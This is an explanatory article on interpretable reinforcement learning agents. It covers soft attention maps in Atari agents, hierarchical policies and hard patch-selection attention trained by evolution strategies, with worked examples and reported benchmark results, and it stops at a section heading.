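# Reinforcement learning agents designed to be interpretable: attention, hierarchical policies and what they leave opaque

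## How an agent chooses an action, and what it means to design it to be interpretable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to master Go and Atari video games, control robots, and plan treatment for sepsis and diabetes. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the action through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple thresholds, with many adjustable weights. None of the intermediate steps can be read as a reason for the action.

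Some researchers build agents in which one part of the computation has a human-readable meaning while the agent runs. An attention mechanism puts a weight on each part of the input, so an observer can see where the information behind an action came from. A hierarchical policy has one level that picks a subtask and another that carries it out, so an observer can see which subtask is under way. Much of the network remains unreadable in both designs.

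### From observation to action

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates reinforcement learning with an agent that manages blood sugar in Type 1 diabetes. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the patient's glucose level, diet, exercise and weight. It chooses an action, a dose of insulin, and then receives a reward, a single number that is positive if the patient's blood sugar is in a healthy range and negative if it is not.

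One observation is rarely enough to act on. A single glucose reading, for example, does not show whether the level is rising or falling. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) therefore gives the agent an internal state that serves as its memory of what it has observed. The agent's policy is a function that maps this state to the probability of each action. After the agent acts, an update rule combines the old state, the action and the new observation into the next state.

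The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run, which may mean accepting less of it now. Insulin takes time to work, so a dose that does nothing for the current reading may be the right one. To handle such delays most agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward from the present situation. For a policy $\pi$ and a situation $s$ it is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

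where $r_0, r_1, r_2$ are the rewards at successive steps, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below one, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A close relative, the Q-function, gives a separate estimate for each available action. Some agents have no policy beyond taking the action with the highest Q-value.

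An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen receives colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels, or about 100,000 numbers each. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) describe a conventional network for this task, which they used as a baseline for their own design. Each frame first goes through a stack of convolutional layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each grid, and later layers do the same to the records of earlier ones. The result goes into a recurrent layer of 256 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, along with the previous action and reward. The recurrent layer's output at each step is part of its input at the next, which is how the agent carries information through time.

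Two output layers take the 256 numbers as input. One produces the value estimate, and the other produces a score for every action. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

The numbers at the two ends of this chain have a plain meaning. An input is the brightness of a pixel, and an output is the probability of pressing "left" or the expected score. Nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers in between. Training adjusts the weights to make actions more probable if they turned out better than the value function predicted, and any arrangement of the intermediate numbers that achieves this will do. For example, swapping two of the 256 memory units, together with all their connections, doesn't change how the agent plays. Each intermediate number is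 also a mixture of many earlier ones, so tracing it back leads to most of the image and, through the memory, to much earlier frames. A particular unit may still track something recognisable, such as the position of the ball, but an investigator has to discover that by experiment.

This is true of neural networks generally. Rudin and colleagues describe further difficulties specific to reinforcement learning. Actions have long-term consequences, states and actions depend on each other, and the agent gathers its own data by exploring. To understand why a dose of insulin was sensible, a doctor may need to know both what the agent observed in the current hour and what its estimates implied about the next several hours.

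### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

There are broadly two ways to examine the inside of such a network. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2021) describes interpretability as a passive quality of the model, meaning that a person can read all or part of it as it stands. It describes explainability as something a person does to a model from outside, usually after training, using a separate method that produces an account of the model's decisions. Because the literature uses the two words inconsistently, "interpretable by design" and "post hoc explanation" are clearer labels.

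The saliency map is a typical post hoc explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes one version, in which the investigator blurs a small region of the screen, runs the trained network again and measures how much the policy and the value estimate change. Repeating this across the image shows which regions matter. The method is convenient because the network needs no modification. But the map comes from a series of experiments on the network, and it can mislead. Glanois and colleagues warn that a post hoc explanation may seem to make sense without reflecting the model's actual inner workings. Mott and colleagues point out that a saliency map also cannot reveal a decision that rests on the *absence* of something, since there is nothing on the screen to blur.

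An interpretable policy chooses the agent's actions, while a post hoc explanation describes how another model chooses them. The same decision tree can serve as either. A tree that imitates a trained network is a post hoc explanation as long as the network still chooses the actions. If the tree replaces the network, it becomes an interpretable policy, and there is no longer a separate model for it to misrepresent.

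An agent designed to be interpretable may be only partly so. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Choosing a particular network architecture counts as such a constraint. They distinguish models whose full calculation a person can follow from those a person can follow only in part. Glanois and colleagues use a finer scale, on which a model is *simulatable* if a person could work through it by hand, and *decomposable* if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations makes intuitive sense. A model's type does not guarantee either quality. A huge decision tree is not simulatable, while a network with a handful of units may be. They rate the attention-based agents in their survey as partly decomposable.

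Other surveys group the same agents differently. Saulières places hierarchical policies among the "inherently understandable" ones, where they are the largest group, with 20 of 54 works. The same survey lists attention elsewhere, as one of several ways to produce saliency maps. Rudin and colleagues classify the agent of Mott and colleagues under post hoc explanations. The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate the attention mechanism from its use as an explanation. The attention weights are there by design, as part of the computation that produces the action. The claim that a picture of those weights *explains* the action is an interpretation made afterwards, and it may be wrong.

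Interpretability also depends on the audience. Glanois and colleagues acknowledge that what an engineer finds intelligible may be useless to a patient, and they mostly take the engineer's perspective. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, only 55 included a user study. The rest relied largely on the designers' own judgement of what is interpretable.

### Three things to ask about an action

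When a self-driving car brakes, a passenger might want to know which information the car's agent used, the pedestrian at the kerb or the shadow of a tree. The passenger might also want to know what the braking is for, since braking to let someone cross and braking to pull into a parking space look alike for the first second. A third question is what rule turned the information into an action, including how close a pedestrian must be, and how fast they must be moving, before the car brakes.

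Knowing what information an agent used, what its aim was or what rule it followed does not tell us the other two. An engineer who learns that the agent used the pixels showing the pedestrian still does not know whether it responded to the pedestrian's distance, speed or coat colour. The label "parking" fits both a car that is parking well and one that is about to hit a bollard. Explaining the rule is the most demanding of the three, because anyone who knows the rule can predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Attention is a way to identify the information used, and hierarchy is a way to identify the aim.

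### Attention as a weighted read-out

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, give the general definition. An attention function takes a query and a set of key-value pairs, all of them vectors, that is, short lists of numbers. It returns a weighted sum of the values, and the weight on each value depends on how well its key matches the query. In an agent that looks at images, each location on a coarse grid over the screen has its own key and its own value vector. The key is the label that the query matches against, and the value vector is the content to be read out. (Value vectors have nothing to do with the value function.)

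In an example with four locations, the query is (2, 1). A location's match score is the inner product of the query and the location's key, which is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Location A has key (2, 0), so its score is 2×2 + 1×0 = 4. Softmax then turns the four scores into weights, just as it turned action scores into probabilities.

| Location | Key | Match score | $e$ to the power of the score | Weight | Value vector |
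|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.92 | (3, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.05 | (0, 4) |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | (2, 2) |
| D | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | (−5, 0) |

The fourth column adds up to 59.32, so A's weight is 54.60 divided by 59.32, or 0.92. The read-out is 0.92 times A's value vector, plus 0.05 times B's, plus 0.02 times each of the other two, or about (2.71, −0.70). (The weights sum to exactly one before rounding.) This is close to A's own vector of (3, −1) because softmax exaggerated the differences between the scores.

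Vaswani and colleagues add a refinement that doesn't change the principle: they divide each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key before applying softmax. They suspected that vectors with many entries otherwise produce scores so large that training stalls. Layers of the network compute the query, key and value vectors, and training adjusts those layers along with the rest of the network.

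The four weights, drawn as bright and dark patches over the screen, are the attention map. How useful the map is for understanding the agent depends on where the attention mechanism sits in the network. If the read-out is a bottleneck that all task information must pass through, a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the action at that step. The map then shows something about the computation itself, whereas a saliency map shows how the network responds to changes to its input. Mott and colleagues built their agent around such a bottleneck.

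The arithmetic also shows how such maps can mislead. A weight is a location's share of the mixture, but the location's effect also depends on its value vector. If D's value vector had been (−500, 0), its weight of under 0.02 would have shifted the first number of the read-out by more than 8, outweighing A's contribution. The map also can't show that nothing on the screen matched, because the weights always sum to one. Four equally poor matches get a quarter each, just as four equally good ones would. The read-out, here (2.71, −0.70), has no more evident meaning than any other numbers in the middle of a network. The map shows which locations it came from, but ordinary network layers turn it into an action.

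### Policies with two levels

Someone on the way to work might run down the street away from the office. A stranger who saw only the running would be puzzled, but knowing that the current subtask is "catch the bus" would explain both the running and the next few minutes of standing still at the stop. The commuter has chosen a subtask at one level and is taking individual strides at another.

In a hierarchical policy, the higher level picks a subtask or subgoal based on the situation. The lower level then chooses actions, step by step, until the subtask ends and the higher level picks again. Researchers often call the subtask policies options or skills. Because one higher-level choice covers many actions, a record of those choices is a much shorter account of an episode than a record of every action. It also gives some information about the agent's behavior over time, which an attention map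 for a single frame does not.

Saulières notes that researchers originally developed hierarchical reinforcement learning to improve performance and generalisation on tasks that break into parts, rather than to make agents readable. Saulières counts 12 of the 20 hierarchical works in the survey as concerned with interpretability. Whether the higher level's choices mean anything to a person depends on how the subtasks came about. "Catch the bus" is informative because people already know what it means. If the agent invents its own subtasks during training, the observer may learn only that subtask 3 is active.

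Even when an agent's skills are well named, the names don't explain why the agent chose a skill or how the skill produces each action. A stranger who knows that a commuter is catching the bus still doesn't know why the commuter chose it over the bicycle. Similarly, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that a hierarchical agent's structure identifies the active skill but does not expose the process that selected it. The individual actions are also hard to explain because the lower level is normally an ordinary neural network, and Glanois and colleagues observe that designers of hierarchical agents rarely claim that this level is interpretable.

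So in both designs, a person still cannot read the rule that turns information into an action, unless the designer replaces the network with something readable, such as a decision tree or a short program.

### The position in 2021

In July 2021 Rudin and colleagues named interpretable reinforcement learning as one of ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning. They knew of "no general interpretable well-performing methods for deep reinforcement learning" that made an agent's actions or intent transparent. The progress they saw was in post hoc explanation, in which they included attention. Most methods that produced readable policies needed a world already described in symbols, such as "block 1 is on block 2", and could not start from raw images.

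Even advocates of interpretable models have been cautious about reinforcement learning. Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they point to image classifiers that became much more interpretable without losing accuracy. For reinforcement learning, however, they left it as an open problem to establish when an interpretable policy as accurate as the black box exists. Glanois and colleagues, writing the same year, also thought current methods could not make agents fully interpretable for complex tasks such as driving. They suggested settling for a hierarchy with readable subgoals at the top and lower levels that might stay opaque. Emunds and colleagues built an agent along those lines five years later, and they still open their paper by calling deep reinforcement learning difficult to interpret.

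## Soft attention: an agent that queries the image from its memory

In 2019 Mott and colleagues at DeepMind built an agent that receives all its information about the current screen through four attention maps. At each step the agent's memory produces four queries. Each query returns a short summary of the frame, weighted towards the locations whose keys match it, and the agent acts on the four summaries. The attention is soft: every location contributes to a summary in proportion to its weight. Small changes in the weights cause small changes in the output, so ordinary gradient-based training can adjust the whole network at once, including where it attends, using only the game's reward.

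### From the screen to the action

The frame first goes through a vision network, which consists of convolutional layers followed by a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer with its own memory at every location of a grid. In symbols,

$$O(t),\; s_{\text{vis}}(t) = \text{vis}\big(X(t),\; s_{\text{vis}}(t-1)\big)$$

where $X(t)$ is the frame, $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the recurrent layer's memory and $O(t)$ is the output, a grid of 27 by 20 locations with 128 numbers at each. With this memory, the output can reflect which way a ball is moving.

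The network then splits the 128 numbers at each location into a key of 8 numbers and a value vector of 120. It appends the same 64 numbers to both, encoding the location's position on the grid. The fixed table of these position encodings is called the spatial basis. Each key in the grid $K$ therefore has 72 entries, and each value vector in the grid $V$ has 184.

The queries come from elsewhere. A second recurrent layer, an LSTM of 256 units, serves as the agent's main memory, and a small three-layer network $Q$ turns its state into four queries:

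$$q^1, \dots, q^4 = Q\big(s_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1)\big)$$

The agent computes its queries from its state at the previous step, so the new frame does not affect them. Mott and colleagues call this arrangement "top-down". In the self-attention used by most transformers, the queries come from the input itself.

The rest of the attention step is the arithmetic of the four-location example, with 540 locations and four queries. For query $n$ and the location in row $i$ and column $j$, the match score, the weight and the read-out are

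$$\tilde{A}^n_{i,j} = \sum_l q^n_l K_{i,j,l} \qquad A^n_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i',j'})} \qquad a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{i,j} V_{i,j,c}$$

where $l$ and $c$ count through the entries of the key and the value vector. A query with its own map is an attention head, and Mott and colleagues call the read-out $a^n$ its answer. The four answers and the four queries go into the main memory, together with the previous action and reward:

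$$o(t),\; s_{\text{LSTM}}(t) = \text{LSTM}\big(a^1, \dots, a^4, q^1, \dots, q^4, s_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1)\big)$$

Ordinary layers turn the output $o(t)$ into action probabilities and a value estimate. The new memory state then produces the queries for the next frame.

### What the sum over locations removes

The vision network's grid holds 540 × 128 = 69,120 numbers, while the four answers together hold 4 × 184 = 736. The sum over locations restricts the agent further. If a map spreads its weight over an enemy, the player and a stretch of empty sea, the answer blends their value vectors, and later layers may be unable to separate them. Training therefore favours maps that concentrate on a few locations, which are also the easiest for a person to read. But Mott and colleagues note that a broad map can still be useful if different objects affect different entries of the value vector, because the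 sum keeps those entries separate.

The sum also erases position, because the order of its terms makes no difference. Suppose a query matches balls, and all the weight falls on the one location that contains a ball. Without the spatial basis, the answer would be nearly the same whether the ball was at the top left or the bottom right, since convolutional layers apply the same weights everywhere and so supply little information about absolute position. With the basis attached, the answer includes the location's 64 position numbers as well as its content.

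Each of the 64 numbers in the spatial basis $S$ is a product of two waves, one running down the screen and one running across it. If both are cosine waves, the number for the location in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\cos\frac{u\pi i}{27} \times \cos\frac{v\pi j}{20}$$

where 27 and 20 are the height and width of the grid and $u$ and $v$ are the frequencies of the two waves. With $u = 1$, the vertical wave falls from 1 at the top of the screen to about −1 at the bottom. With $u = 2$ it falls and comes back up. Mott and colleagues use four cosine and four sine waves in each direction, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. The slow waves give a rough position and the fast ones refine it.

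### Scores on 57 Atari games

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games and reported human-normalised scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The attention agent's median score was 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for a feedforward baseline, which had no recurrent memory, and 45.0% for an LSTM baseline. This result was competitive with the best agents of its kind in 2019 and was evidence that a designer could add a readable bottleneck without giving up performance.

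The medians make the attention agent look better than the game-by-game results do, however. It beat the feedforward baseline on 26 games, lost to it on 26 and tied on five. The LSTM baseline was erratic, scoring 7,526% on Demon Attack but only 2.0% on Pong, where the other two agents both scored 118.1%. Its low median is probably due more to failed training runs than to any weakness of memory without attention.

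On a few games the attention agent hardly learned. It scored 12.3% on Chopper Command, where the baselines scored 5,885.2% and 8,622.1%, and 2.1% on Battle Zone, where they scored 151.9% and 216.2%. In the published NeurIPS reviews of Mott and colleagues' paper, one reviewer found these failures puzzling because the agent could always spread its attention evenly. But evenly spread attention would give the agent an average of the whole screen, whereas the baselines keep the layout. Another reviewer asked whether the maps showed why the agent failed on such games. The published paper doesn't address this, although a diagnosis of failure would be one of the most useful things a map could provide.

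Mott and colleagues trained two altered agents on seven games to test whether it matters that the queries come from memory. One used learned queries that stayed the same at every step. The other had no queries and weighted each location by the length of its key vector.

| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
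| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

The median score was 541.1% with queries from memory, 274.7% with fixed queries and 274.5% with none. Mott and colleagues report significant drops without queries from memory on six of the seven games, though on Enduro the three agents are level. On Seaquest, scores rose instead. They suggest that its enemies arrive in such a regular pattern that the game requires few sequential decisions. But the agent with queries from memory scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main experiment and 28.2% here, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gap. A NeurIPS reviewer also noted that queries from memory differ from fixed ones in two ways, because they carry information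 about the task and change over time. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped, so the reviewer proposed a comparison with an agent that learned a separate mask for each time step.

### Patterns in the maps

Mott and colleagues displayed attention maps by laying them over the game frame so that heavily weighted areas appeared bright. In most games, the bright areas covered the player, enemies and power-ups. They often covered the score display too, which is useful for estimating future reward.

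In maze games such as Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, a bright trail ran from the player's character along the corridors ahead. If a ghost was on the trail, another trail appeared along a different route, and the agent avoided the ghost. Mott and colleagues interpret this as the agent scanning possible future paths for danger.

They describe another pattern as a "trip-wire". In Space Invaders, two bright spots in the attention map moved along with the player's ship, one on each side, and when a bullet reached one of them, the ship moved the other way. In Breakout, the attention was spread loosely around the ball until the ball passed a certain point. It then narrowed to a spot on the ball's path, and the agent moved the paddle when the ball got there. These descriptions are interpretations of videos. To confirm that the spot triggers the movement, someone would have to change what happens there and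 watch how the agent responds. Independent researchers have since run tests of this kind on claims drawn from such maps.

The design also allows a more exact analysis. Because every key has a content part and a position part, the match score is a sum of two terms:

$$\text{what}_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{8} q_l K_{i,j,l} \qquad \text{where}_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{64} q_{8+l}\, S_{i,j,l}$$

A query with zeros in its position entries matches an object wherever it appears on the screen, and the position part of the answer then gives the object's location. A query with zeros in its content entries returns whatever is at a chosen place. Queries can also combine content and position, for example to match enemies in the top left corner.

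Softmax raises $e$ to the power of the total score, so the content ("what") and position ("where") terms each contribute a factor to the weight. If "what" exceeds "where" by $\log 10$ (about 2.3), the content factor is ten times the position factor. Mott and colleagues take the difference between the terms at each location, cap it at $\log 10$ in either direction and multiply it by the attention weight, so that unattended locations drop out. They colour the result red where content dominates and blue where position does.

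In the racing game Enduro, this analysis showed differences between the heads. One head attended to the horizon using a query that mixed content and position, then switched to content when a car appeared and stayed on that car. Another used mostly position and attended to the road just ahead of the player. A third used mostly content and attended to the player's own car and the score. Unlike a saliency map, the analysis gives part of the reason a location received its weight, but it doesn't show what the agent did with the information it retrieved.

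### How the designers tested the maps

Mott and colleagues tested whether the objects an agent attends to influence its actions. They pasted a fish, one of the game's enemies, into the video shown to a trained Seaquest agent, at a time and place where fish never appeared in training. Attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned towards it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot did nothing, and the agent turned back and fired again. The result rules out a memorised sequence of moves, but it doesn't establish that the attention map explains the reaction, since an agent without any attention mechanism might also shoot at an unexpected fish.

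Another test addressed the possibility that large value vectors make up for small weights. Mott and colleagues therefore reran trained agents with the small weights removed. They set a weight to zero if it was below a fraction $t$ of the largest weight in its map, and rescaled the rest to sum to one:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{i,j}(t) = \begin{cases} A_{i,j} & \text{if } A_{i,j} \ge t \cdot \max A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{A}_{i,j}(t) = \frac{\tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{i,j}(t)}{\sum_{i',j'} \tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{i',j'}(t)}$$

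They report no loss of performance on four games for thresholds up to 0.1. At that threshold the agents kept 88 ± 11% of their score on Breakout, 89 ± 13% on Ms. Pac-Man, 98 ± 12% on Space Invaders and 116 ± 29% on Seaquest. With 15 runs per setting, the results are also consistent with a real loss of 10% on Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. But the agents did not depend on the faint parts of their maps for most of their play. Because the threshold is tied to the largest weight, it removes most of a sharply peaked map but very little of a diffuse one, so the test is more demanding for peaked maps. Mott and colleagues found heads of both kinds.

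They also compared the attention maps with saliency maps, which they made by blurring the last frame of a run of more than 200 frames, one point at a time. On Ms. Pac-Man, the points that affected the policy coincided with one head's map, close to the character. The points that affected the value estimate coincided with another head's map, further along the possible paths. In the feedforward baseline, the value estimate depended mostly on the score display. The two methods work differently but gave similar maps, though the agreement is visual and comes from example frames.

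### A precursor and a lighter design

Attention in Atari agents predates this work by four years. Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, described an agent, DARQN, that a team had developed at a hackathon. Its vision network divides the screen into a 7 by 7 grid with a vector $v_i$ of 256 numbers at each location. A small network weighs each location using that vector and the memory state $h_{t-1}$ from the previous step:

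$$g_i = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(w^\top \tanh(A v_i + W h_{t-1} + b)\big)$$

Here $w$, $A$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $Z$ makes the 49 weights sum to one. The agent passes the weighted sum of the vectors $v_i$ to an LSTM and takes the action with the highest Q-value. As in the later design, memory influences where the agent attends, but DARQN has a single attention map and no spatial basis.

On Seaquest, the soft-attention agent averaged 7,263 points, against 1,284 for DQN, the standard agent of the time. But on Breakout it averaged only 11, against DQN's 241. The Seaquest attention maps made sense to a human viewer, because the agent attended to the oxygen gauge before the submarine surfaced to refill its air, then shifted to the submarine as it rose. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that the Breakout score was low because they had trained the memory on sequences that were too short. Longer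 sequences helped a little, but not enough to match DQN.

The missing position code is another possible reason for DARQN's failure on Breakout, since a player needs to know where the ball is. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added a sum over locations to their own agent, and its average score fell on all six games they tried, from 5,094 to 1,917 on Enduro. But they also trained a version of DARQN without the recurrent memory, and it scored 601 on Breakout, almost as much as their baseline's 618. The sum does discard useful information, but it can't be the whole reason for DARQN's failure, because this version used the same kind of sum and still learned the game, though with a different training method and ten times as many steps.

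Nikulin and colleagues added a small attention module to a standard Atari network, between the convolutional layers and the layers that choose the action. This made the network about 9% larger. In their main design, the module multiplies the features at each location by a weight and leaves them in place instead of summing them across locations. The weights don't have to sum to one, and forcing them to do so lowered the score on five of the six games. With five training runs per game, the agent performed about as well as the unmodified network, or better.

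Its attention maps are coarse, because each location on the final grid covers a large patch of the screen. Nikulin and colleagues built another version with much smaller patches, which produced sharp maps. To fit it into memory, they had to bring back the sum over locations, and it averaged 866 points on Beam Rider, against 6,634 for the coarse version. Because the coarse version keeps the features in place, later layers can amplify a location whose weight is always low, so a dark area on the map is weaker evidence that the agent ignored it.

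Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. Most of the maps matched human gaze better than chance, and no design was consistently the best. A map that matches human gaze looks sensible to people, but an agent may use quite different information to play the same game.

Two Breakout examples from Nikulin and colleagues show how much interpretation a map requires. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. One agent's attention jumped to the end of the tunnel as soon as it was complete, which they took as a sign that the agent had recognised a good strategy. Another agent's attention stayed on the upper part of the screen after it had knocked out several bricks there. They speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and just aimed wherever it had already hit. Both accounts are plausible,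 but the maps alone can't confirm either.

### Maps that miss their objects

A map is also misleading if its bright spots are in the wrong place. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) reviewed the videos released by Mott and colleagues and found many displaced spots. In Space Invaders, one head's attention to the enemies appeared too far up and to the left, and another's too far down and to the left. In River Raid, a single fuel tank had several spots around it. They also list games, including Boxing and Crazy Climber, in which the agent played well but they could not make sense of its maps.

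They attribute this to the convolutional layers. These layers process patches of the image that normally overlap, so one object affects several neighbouring grid locations, and attending to any of them may be equally useful to the agent. Researchers draw the map by stretching the coarse grid back over the screen, and a stretched cell may not line up with the object.

The Interpretable Feature Extractor of Pham and Cangelosi has two stages. In the first, the convolutional patches don't overlap, so each grid location corresponds to exactly one block of pixels. The agent computes a single soft attention map over these blocks and multiplies the features by it. The second stage then applies ordinary overlapping convolutions to prepare the features for choosing an action. This stage matters because overlapping patches help an agent learn, and a version without it scored worse. Across 57 Atari games,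 the full design performed about as well as the same network with overlapping patches throughout.

Pham and Cangelosi report clear and accurate maps for all 57 games, but they judged this by eye and acknowledge that no standard measure of interpretability exists. Their fix also deals only with location. The second stage receives the whole weighted grid and mixes neighbouring locations freely, so the agent has no bottleneck as narrow as the four answers in Mott and colleagues' agent.

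### Soft attention in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents often add a further constraint or training signal to determine where attention goes. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) reduces the attention map to five numbers that describe one blurred region, and trains it partly by comparing how different gazes affected the reward. This map is easy to read, but it can't mark two distant objects without also covering the space between them. In *Attention from Action, for Action*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Seeker, a system for robots that learn by imitation. Seeker learns where to look by predicting the right action, without human labels of the important regions.

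Another approach is to remove connections altogether. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, use self-attention, in which every location on the screen sends a query to every other. The network learns a probability of keeping the connection between each pair of locations, and dropped connections get a weight of exactly zero. With several attention layers, a location may also influence the action indirectly. Horsch and colleagues therefore count all unbroken paths from input to output and penalise the network when the count departs from a target, usually 5% of the possible paths.

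They trained agents on 200 levels of each of several video games and tested them on new levels. In Dodgeball, where only nearby threats matter, the average score rose from 3.85 with ordinary attention to 10.95 with sparse attention. In Maze, where the agent needs most of the picture, it rose only from 4.88 to 5.41. The attention maps for Dodgeball showed ordinary attention covering distant enemies and bits of wall, while sparse attention covered the agent's immediate surroundings on both new and familiar levels. The higher scores make these maps more credible, because an agent that had stopped using irrelevant details should cope better when those details change.

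Attention is much less informative in a network that wasn't designed to be interpretable. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a transformer that plays an online strategy game in which each player tries to find and capture the other's hidden general. Most of its 56 attention heads had no clear interpretation. One head looked like a running guess about the hidden general's position. Its attention started as a broad band at the minimum distance the rules allow, narrowed to about a third of the map after first contact with the enemy, and settled on the general once it was in view. However, this head put more attention on the general's location than any of the others, and its pattern doesn't show that the agent's moves depend on it.

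In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use each other's attention maps. Two agents that had never trained together had to pick the same card out of five. Their only communication was that each received the other's latest attention map as part of its input. They agreed 82% of the time, where chance is 20%. Agreement fell to chance when the researchers either removed the partner's map or left out a training signal that pulled attention onto the cards, so the maps were informative partly because training had forced them to be. The researchers tested only AI partners and leave open whether people could use the maps in the same way.

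## Hard attention: an agent that acts on ten patches of the image

Soft attention lets every location in the image have some influence on the action, whereas hard attention keeps a few locations and discards the rest. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) describes an agent that cuts each frame into 529 small squares, picks ten, and gives only their positions to the controller, which chooses the action. The controller receives no pixels, which strictly limits what it can use. But Tang and colleagues also trained a version that drives a car around a track while all ten of its chosen squares lie off the road.

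### An election among patches

The agent first shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels. A window of 7 by 7 pixels then moves across it in steps of four pixels, with 23 stops in each direction, which gives 529 overlapping patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 147 numbers.

Two learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_q$, turn each patch into a key and a query of only four numbers each. The agent matches every patch against every patch, including itself, and applies softmax to each row of the resulting 529 by 529 table:

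$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^\top}{\sqrt{147}}\right) \qquad \text{votes}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} A_{i,j}$$

Here $X$ holds one patch per row. Each row of $A$ sums to one, so Tang and colleagues treat it as a ballot on which patch $i$ divides a single vote among all the patches. The sum of column $j$ is the total vote for patch $j$. In a made-up example with three patches, the kerb wins:

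| Ballot of | Votes for grass | Votes for kerb | Votes for road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Kerb | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes. It takes the row and column of each patch's centre, scales them to lie between 0 and 1, and passes these 20 numbers to an LSTM with 16 units. It has no value vectors and computes no weighted sum. The LSTM's memory lets it follow how the points move from frame to frame, and its output determines the action.

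The keys and queries contain no information about position, so the votes a patch receives depend on its content. The controller, however, receives only the locations of the selected patches. The interactive version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* explains that locations are enough because the selector and the controller train together as one system. If the selector always picks kerbs, for example, the controller doesn't need each point to be labelled as a kerb.

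The queries also come from the current frame, whereas in Mott and colleagues' Atari agent they come from memory. The agent therefore selects the same ten patches whenever it sees the same frame, whatever happened earlier in the game.

### Training without gradients

Gradient-based training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would change the result. Suppose the tenth patch has 3.20 votes and the eleventh has 3.10. A tiny change in the weights might move these totals to 3.19 and 3.11, but the same ten patches are still selected, the controller receives the same 20 numbers, and the car steers exactly as before. The slope is zero, so it gives no direction in which to improve the selector. A change big enough to swap the two patches makes the controller's input jump, and the slope is undefined at the jump.

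Tang and colleagues therefore used Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES), which needs only the final scores. In each generation, it creates 256 versions of the agent by adding random variation to its current best guess at the weights. On the driving task, each version's fitness is its average score over 16 drives. CMA-ES then shifts the guess towards the better versions and adjusts the random variation for the next generation, widening it along combinations of weights that have improved scores and narrowing it when the guess seems close to a good solution.

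The algorithm is practical only because the agent is so small. It keeps a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. The matrix has about 13 million entries for this agent's 3,667 weights, and would have about 22 trillion for a comparison agent with 4.7 million weights.

Hard selection can also be trained with gradients instead of evolution. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image classification in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, using a "straight-through" method. The network makes its predictions with an all-or-nothing mask, but training computes the gradients as if the mask were soft. On chest X-rays, they measured how often the image region that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked. The rate was 0.28 with soft masks, 0.56 with hard masks that blocked the gradient, and 0.76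 with the straight-through method.

### Scores on familiar and altered scenes

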